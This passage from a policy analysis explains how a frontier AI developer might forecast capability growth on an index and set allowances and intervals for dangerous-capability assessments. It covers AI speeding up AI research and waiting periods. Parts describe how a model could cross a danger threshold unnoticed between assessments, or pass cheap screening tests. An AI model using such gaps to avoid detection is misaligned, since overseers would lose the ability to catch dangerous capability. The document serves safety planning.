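| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | above the old line by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | above the old line |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | on the raised trend since Mythos Preview |

The scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from a smaller set of 11 evaluations, on which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 158.3. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview after nine weeks. That is about 14 points a year, the same rate as before the Mythos Preview jump. Anthropic described this as the same trend line it had seen since Claude 3 Opus, shifted up by that jump.

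The jump then reached the Opus models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released 108 days after Mythos Preview, was the first Opus model above the old trend line. It scored 6.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, though the two scores come from different sets of benchmarks. The old trend would have added 2.1 points in the eight weeks between them. A developer that sets a separate allowance for each model family should expect a jump in one family to reach the others, perhaps before the next six-monthly assessment.

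Epoch's public scores follow the same pattern, so Anthropic's internal benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. On Epoch's scale, a line through Anthropic's nine best models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 rises 14.0 points a year. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are within half a point of that line. Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, is 4.6 points above it, and Opus 5 is 2.0 points above.

It's less clear that growth stayed at the old rate after the jump. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration in Mythos 5.1, but that model's interval is almost 11 points wide, or more than nine months of growth at the old rate. Anthropic had warned in April that too few benchmarks were hard enough to measure its best models precisely. By November, Epoch had scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about 8 points above Fable 5.1. The AECI detected the original jump, but it could easily have missed a moderate speed-up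 over the following months.

Whether other developers should expect a similar jump depends on its cause. Anthropic attributed the jump to specific research advances that it would not describe publicly. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributed it to Mythos Preview's greater size, and suspected that Anthropic had also waited longer than usual before evaluating the model. If size was the main cause, other developers can plan for a similar jump when they train a much larger model. A research advance is harder to plan for, because they won't know when they will make one of their own.

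### What carries over between model families

Research on scaling offers some guidance on what a developer can borrow. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, as Ruan and colleagues found, and *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) builds a forecasting method on a similar idea. It assumes that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine benchmark scores, and that these skills depend on a model's size and amount of training data. Simplified to one skill and to total compute, the formula is

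skill = family constant + slope × ln(compute)

The slope is the same for all families, while the constant represents how efficient each family is. A forecaster can therefore take the slope from other families' data and estimate a new family's constant from one model, without needing several sizes of model from every family.

If a developer scales up a model without changing its training recipe, the constant cancels out, and a borrowed slope is all it needs to convert growth in compute into a gain. But a new generation of models usually has a new recipe, so the gain has a second part:

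gain = (new constant − old constant) + slope × ln(growth in compute)

The change in the constant is where developers are likely to differ, and other companies' models can't reveal it in advance.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) tested this kind of borrowing in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitting more than 1,000 scaling laws to results from 485 published models. Families scaled differently, but often similarly enough to predict a large model's performance from one smaller model of the same design, with the rest of the formula taken from other families. They also found that models trained in the same way can vary a good deal by chance, so several small models are sometimes a better guide than one large one. These scaling laws describe how performance changes with size, so the study supports borrowing a conversion from compute into performance, but it doesn't show that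 developers improve at the same rate over time.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by researchers at MIT, used data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, general progress over time, and company-specific efficiency. Among frontier models, higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Private methods mattered more for smaller models, because some companies could consistently reach a given level of performance with less compute.

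This makes it more reasonable for a frontier developer to use the industry's growth rate, provided that its compute is growing about as fast as its competitors'. A modest difference in compute growth has little effect. Under the conversion from compute to ECI points estimated by Ho and colleagues, a developer whose compute grows 4x a year would gain only about 1 to 1.5 ECI points a year more than one whose compute grows 3x.

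The same study found that one company's models can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they use compute. By the same conversion, a 40-fold difference is worth about 15 to 18 ECI points, or more than a year of frontier growth. Such an extreme difference is unlikely between a developer's successive flagship models, but its older or smaller models may still be a worse guide to its next flagship than another company's recent flagship.

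### Why followers can grow faster

Followers have some advantages that the leader lacks. They know that a capability is possible, they can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), and they can copy published methods that worked without repeating the failed experiments.

Moonshot's best ECI score rose from 140.6 in July 2025 to 157.3 a year later, or 16.6 points a year, compared with 14.8 for the frontier. But developers behind the frontier don't always catch up. DeepSeek's R1 was 3 points behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, and its V4-Pro was 12.5 points behind in April 2026. By August, DeepSeek had cut the gap to about 7 points.

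Distillation should help a follower less as it approaches the models it is copying. If a developer is now close to the frontier, extending the growth rate from its catch-up period would therefore make the allowance for further growth too large. For a developer that has fallen behind, an allowance based on its low recent growth rate may be too small, because that rate is weak evidence of how fast it could catch up. An estimate for a follower should give the size of the gap as much weight as the growth rate.

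### Partial pooling

A developer doesn't have to choose between its own slope and the industry's. *Partial pooling* is a standard statistical method for combining them. It gives more weight to the developer's own slope when that slope is precise, and more weight to the group's average when developers tend to grow at similar rates:

pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

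Here s is the standard error of the developer's slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across developers. If τ is close to zero, all developers' models improve at about the same rate, so the developer should use the average. If s is close to zero, the developer should rely on its own data.

The slopes fitted earlier for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek average 12.9 points a year, with a variance of about 6. Estimation error accounts for about 2 of that variance, based on the average squared standard error. That leaves about 4 for real differences between developers, so the standard deviation of those differences, τ, is about 2 points a year.

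Anthropic's slope is 15.5 with a standard error of 1.5, so

w = 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64

pooled slope = 0.64 × 15.5 + 0.36 × 12.9 = 14.6 points a year

Pooling lowers Anthropic's expected six-month gain from about 7.7 points to 7.3. It also lowers the standard error of the slope from 1.5 to about 1.2, ignoring any error in the group average. Google's slope, which is estimated from only six models and has a standard error of 2.2, would get a weight of 0.45.

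Four developers are too few to estimate τ precisely. But raising τ from 1 to 4 would raise Anthropic's pooled slope only from 13.7 to 15.2, which changes the six-month gain by less than a point. Which developers are included can matter more. DeepSeek lowers the average, and without it the other three would average 14.0. A developer's slope should be pooled with those of developers in a similar position, which for Anthropic means companies near the frontier with plenty of compute.

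Some developers may not want slower competitors' growth rates to reduce their allowance. They could use the higher of their own slope and the pooled slope, which would be more cautious but would add a margin of unstated size. Using the pooled slope with a lower exceedance probability is clearer.

Pooling growth rates improves only the estimate of average growth. For Anthropic, it reduces the slope's standard error by the equivalent of about 0.15 points over six months, far less than the 5-point step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. A developer still needs an upper bound, such as the random-walk bound, and can pool information about jumps to help set it. A developer that has seen only small steps can use the largest step among its peers as a stress case, which for these four developers is Google's 8.4 points.

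### When pooling fails

The formula assumes that a developer's past growth rate still applies, which may not be true after the developer changes its training recipe. By August 2024, OpenAI's best ECI score had risen about 2 points a year since GPT-4, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points. Then OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, and its best score rose 13.6 points in 133 days. Pooling OpenAI's growth rate with its competitors' rates would have helped very little, because even Anthropic's rate of about 11 points a year up to June 2024 implied a gain of only 4 points over those 133 days.

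Meta is an even larger example. Its best score rose at about 6 points a year between Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta's next model in Epoch's table, Muse Spark, came out a year later under a new name and scored 19.5 points higher. A forecast based on the Llama growth rate would have been almost 14 points too low.

Pooling also fails if all the developers speed up together. From 9 June to 9 November 2026, Anthropic's pooled slope implied a gain of 6.1 points, but its best score rose by 11.5. OpenAI's score rose by about 12 points in the seven months to mid-November, when GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's rate was therefore over 20 points a year, compared with its fitted slope of 14.1. Developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other's products, so forecast errors for different developers aren't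 independent, and averaging over more developers can't remove the error they share.

After a major change of recipe, a developer should therefore stop relying on its old slope and measure the effect of the change. It can train several small models with the old recipe and several with the new one, then compare their capability at equal compute to estimate the change in the family constant. Small experiments are sometimes misleading, so the developer should check the estimate against early checkpoints of the large model. If those checkpoints are well ahead of the forecast, it should run the full assessment earlier than planned.

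## A worked allowance and the choice of assessment interval

A hypothetical frontier developer runs a full dangerous-capability assessment in June 2026 on its best model, which scores 162 on the ECI, about level with the record at the time. It plans its next full assessment for December and accepts a 5% chance that capability will rise by more than its allowance before then.

Nobody has defined a dangerous-capability threshold on the ECI, so this example uses an invented one of 175, which gives the developer 13 points of headroom. A real developer would get its threshold by converting a score on its own dangerous-capability test into ECI points.

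### The index route

The developer's own models have improved at about the same rate as the frontier, so it uses the frontier trend. In the random-walk model, scores rise by an average of 14.86 points a year, or 7.4 in six months. The margin for surprises, at a 5% exceedance probability, is another 6.6 points:

allowance = 7.43 + 6.63 = 14.1 points

The projected score is 162 + 14.1 = 176.1, so the model fails. If the developer had allowed only for average growth, the projection would have been 169.4 and the model would have passed easily.

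The same calculation for other intervals gives the following results. (Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.)

| Interval | Average growth | Margin for surprises | Allowance | Projected score | Verdict at 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 165.7 | pass |
| 3 months | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 170.1 | pass |
| 5 months | 6.2 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 174.1 | pass |
| 6 months | 7.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 176.1 | fail |
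| 12 months | 14.9 | 10.4 | 25.2 | 187.2 | fail |

Halving the interval from six months to three cuts the allowance by only 42%, because the margin for surprises shrinks by a smaller proportion than average growth does.

If the developer tests every three months, it also takes the 5% risk twice as often, so its chance of at least one overshoot in six months is nearly 10%. To keep that chance at 5%, it has to limit the risk to about 2.5% per quarter, which raises the three-month allowance to 9.1 points, but the model still passes.

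Epoch AI's published prediction band gives similar allowances. Epoch's trend line reached 162.0 on 11 June 2026, and the upper edge of the band is 9.1 points above that value after three months and 13.3 points above it after six. Shortening the interval reduces the allowance even less here, because the error in the scores is present from the first day.

### The compute route

To estimate the gain from compute, the developer uses the conversion from Ho and colleagues. With their average value for k, and with one unit of their scale worth 26.5 ECI points (the middle of the estimated range), the formula is

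gain in ECI points = 4.45 × ln(growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6x, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 5.5x in six months. The expected gain is 4.45 × ln(5.5) = 7.6 points, almost the same as the 7.4 from the index.

This agreement is partly built in, because Ho and colleagues derived the 6x efficiency gain from the trend in capability scores.

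The upper bounds also agree, but the compute bound is rough. Anson Ho put the chance that efficiency gains exceed 50x a year at about 10%. At 50x, the formula gives 12.3 points, compared with the random walk's 10% bound of 12.5. The compute bound probably overstates the gain, because it combines 50x with the average k instead of a matching lower one.

### When the two routes disagree

The compute route is most useful when the developer's plans differ from the trend. Suppose the developer will finish a training run in November that uses eight times as much compute as the tested model, with methods a year newer. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 8 × 6 = 48, and the expected gain is 17.2 points. Using the matched values of k and efficiency from the individual model families gives a gain between 16 and 18 points. The expected gain is now larger than the 5% bound from the index.

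The developer should rely on its schedule here, because it knows its next step will be larger than the trend implies. It also needs some margin on top of the 17.2 points, but adding the full 6.6 would count part of the jump twice, since past jumps from large training runs helped to set that figure. The exact margin doesn't affect the verdict, because the model fails even without one.

Suppose the developer plans no new pre-training run before December. Six months of better methods would raise effective compute about 2.4x, for an expected gain of 4 points. Cutting the allowance on this basis would be risky, because more post-training could still raise capability, as it did with GPT-5. The developer should keep the 14.1-point allowance unless it commits to a limit on all further training, including reinforcement learning.

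A developer can raise the allowance on the basis of a compute forecast alone, but it should use a forecast to lower the allowance only if it binds itself to the plan behind that forecast.

### What to do when the headroom runs out

With no unusual training run planned, the developer is 1.1 points short. The simplest response is to test sooner. Any interval up to about five months passes, but five months leaves less than a point for everything else the buffer must cover, such as abilities the test failed to bring out.

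If the assessment itself takes a month, a model that crosses the threshold just after one assessment could go unrecognised for four months under a three-month schedule. The allowance for four months is 10.2 points, which still fits.

Public scores suggest what would have happened if the developer had matched the record. In early September, the record was 169 on Epoch's later estimate. Adding the three-month allowance gives 177, so the developer would have failed its September assessment and strengthened its safeguards two months before the record reached 174. But Epoch first scored the record-holding model at 166, which would have given a projection of 174.1 and a narrow pass. The difference between the two estimates is a good reason not to use up the last point of headroom.

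Scheduling assessments by *measured growth* avoids guessing how fast capability will rise over the next few months. If the developer sets aside 6.6 of its 13 points for surprises, it has 6.4 left, which corresponds to a 4.2x rise in effective compute. It could run a full assessment after every 4x rise, as Anthropic's policies once required, or whenever a new checkpoint scores 6 points more than the last fully assessed model. The second trigger needs no conversion from compute to points. Either trigger should also have a calendar limit, in case the measurement misses something.

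A developer can also run cheap automated tests between full assessments. Suppose it runs these tests every month and can complete a full assessment within a month of an alert. It then needs two months' warning. The allowance for two months is 6.0 points, so the developer would start a full assessment of any model that scores 169 or more.

That alert might still come too late after a large jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, so a developer worried about a repeat should set the alert at 167. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview with more compute than its usual trend. If so, Anthropic could have anticipated the jump from its training schedule.

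Cheap tests help only if a dangerous model is very unlikely to fail them. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note on AI that speeds up its own development, gives an example. A company could set ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own won't greatly speed up research. The test only has to rule out a large and sudden speed-up, so it doesn't have to measure the speed-up accurately. The company can begin with easy tasks and write harder ones when its models come close to passing.

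If the developer would rather keep the six-month interval, it can limit scaling. Better methods alone would account for about 2.4x of the allowed 4.2x growth, so its next model could have at most 1.7 times the training compute of the tested one. That is a severe limit for a frontier company, and the limit works only if efficiency improves no faster than expected.

The last option is to apply the stronger safeguards early. This requires no forecast of growth, and once they are in place, the developer can measure its headroom to the next threshold up. The developer doesn't have to apply them all at once. For automated research, Anthropic's 2026 policy mentions the possibility of earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding versions of the same protections.

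### The cost of always triggering

An allowance of 14.1 points sets the alert level at about 161. At the average growth rate, a developer whose model reaches 161 takes another 11 months to reach 175, so it would apply the stronger safeguards 11 months before it needed them. With a three-month allowance, the safeguards would come between six and seven months early. With a 1% exceedance probability and a heavy-tailed distribution, a six-month allowance is about 24 points, and the safeguards would come more than a year and a half early.

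During these extra months, stricter filters block some legitimate users, tighter security slows researchers, and a delayed release loses revenue. If staff see repeated alarms about models that turn out to be well below the threshold, they may also take the next alarm less seriously.

If the allowance is large enough, the test stops affecting the decision. For example, if a policy's thresholds are 12 points apart and the allowance is 14.1, a model triggers the safeguards for the next level before it has reached the current one. The company might be right to keep strong safeguards permanently, especially against a risk like a pandemic. But it should then adopt them as a standing rule and spend the testing money on checking whether the safeguards work.

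A second stage of investigation takes more work than simply letting development continue after an alarm, but it is less disruptive than treating every alarm as proof of danger. If a model passes Forethought's test but the company doubts that it could speed up research much, Forethought suggests pausing development while a few employees use the model in a controlled trial. If the company then decides to continue, it would review that decision every month for six months.

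For the hypothetical developer, the best schedule is probably a full assessment every three months with monthly automated tests in between. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule led to rushed work, so a company with slow tests might need four months between full assessments. The allowance for four months plus a month of testing is 12.1 points, which barely fits.

### When AI speeds up AI research

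These figures are all based on growth continuing at about 15 points a year. Growth could be much faster if AI systems help build their successors, which then help build the next ones.

Anthropic's 2026 policy defines a doubled rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the company would have made in two. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, so effective compute grows 9x a year. Doubling the rate gives 81x growth in one year, not 18x, because the second year's growth multiplies the first's.

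If growth in effective compute speeds up from 9x to 81x a year, the growth a developer has to expect between six-monthly assessments rises from √9 = 3x to √81 = 9x. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so the expected gain doubles from 7.4 to 14.9 ECI points. That exceeds the hypothetical developer's headroom, even before it adds a margin for surprises.

If the developer adds the old margin of 6.6, the allowance is 21.5 points for six months and 11.8 for three. These allowances are probably too low, since technologies that improve faster also tend to fluctuate more. If research runs twice as fast, with the same mixture of successes and failures, three months at the new rate equal six months at the old one. The three-month allowance is then 14.1 points and the model fails. To get back to 8.1 points, the developer would have to test every six weeks.

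Capability growth may already be speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based this conclusion on scores on Anthropic's own index, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

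The hypothetical developer would expect to gain about 10 points in six months at 1.4 times the old rate, and 14 at 1.9 times. At either rate, with the old margins, the model fails on a six-month interval but passes on a three-month one. The case for quarterly assessments is therefore fairly strong, even though nobody knows the exact speed-up.

A developer also has to judge its rate of progress separately from its latest model. According to Zinner, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the automated-research threshold, though the company was uncertain, and the next day Anthropic declared that the company as a whole had met it. The allowance should be based on the judgement about the company's overall progress, because it covers models that don't exist yet.

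### Forethought's 3x threshold

Forethought proposed a threshold that counts software progress but not growth in training compute. It would treat as very dangerous any AI system that could triple a company's pace of software progress relative to 2020–23. A company that used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every year would instead halve it every four months. That is an 8x gain in a year instead of 2x, which Forethought compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without extra training compute.

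Forethought's main worry is that the most extreme risks may arrive only after AI can speed up research, and that progress would then be fastest when companies most need to be careful. It also points out that outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has but can't easily see its algorithms improving. A rival that fears a hidden jump might take more risks to keep up.

Because a 3x speed-up would be so dangerous, Forethought wants companies to act at 2x. It proposes that they measure their progress every two months and pause if they make three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause, unless they already have much stronger protections. The long window makes a short run of lucky results less likely to trigger a pause, but a sudden acceleration could go well past 2x before 18 months of data showed it. Forethought therefore adds the separate test of research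 tasks, and would accept a six-month window if AI is very likely to be the cause.

In Anthropic's example, Forethought's 3x threshold is equivalent to Anthropic's doubled rate. Tripling the pace of software progress raises the yearly software gain from 3x to 27x, and with compute still growing 3x a year, the total is 81x a year. Forethought's 2x warning comes earlier, at 27x a year (9x from software times 3x from compute). The table applies these rates to the worked example and keeps the old margin for surprises.

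| Case | Growth in effective compute a year | Growth in 6 months | Expected gain in 6 months | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9x | 3x | 7.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Software progress doubles (Forethought's warning) | 27x | 5.2x | 11.1 points | 17.8 points |
| Software progress triples, or all progress doubles | 81x | 9x | 14.9 points | 21.5 points |

### Why faster researchers need not mean faster progress

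An estimate of the speed-up based only on how much more productive AI makes a company's staff may be too high, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments. If they write code twice as fast, they may just spend longer waiting for results. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

The amount of code can mislead even more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

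How much such a gain speeds up progress is disputed. Anthropic's April 2026 estimate implied that doubling progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that the fourfold gain staff had reported would, if real, nearly double progress. Redwood doubted that the real speed-up was anywhere near that large and guessed about 1.55x.

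A simple model shows how far apart these views are. Suppose that

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^a

If a fourfold gain in productivity doubles the pace of progress, a is 0.5, and a twofold gain would make progress 1.4 times as fast. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain, a is about 0.19, and a twofold gain would make progress only 1.14 times as fast. In the worked example, this adds 3 points to expected growth over six months in the first case and 1 point in the second.

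METR's later findings fit the higher value better. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that this amounts to a 1.7x speed-up from AI. For a speed-up of that size, staff would have to be about 17 times as productive if a is 0.19, but only about three times as productive if a is 0.5.

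The two companies may define productivity differently, so this comparison is rough. A developer should use staff surveys as an early warning and base its allowance on the measured rate of progress.

### Waiting periods

Another response is to limit how soon each model can help develop the next. In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help develop future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

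The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). For the 14-day wait, it estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

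In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock don't expect his proposals to gain that much time.

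A developer shouldn't reduce its allowance much to account for a waiting period. A two-month delay amounts to about 2.5 ECI points at the old growth rate and 5 at double that rate. But the delay builds up over the whole period before full automation, so only part of it would fall within any one assessment interval.

The wait is more useful as time for testing. A company could run its full assessment during the 60 to 90 days, before the new model has contributed to its successor. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests but probably not for a laboratory trial with people. The wait restricts only one use of the model, so someone could still steal it during testing.
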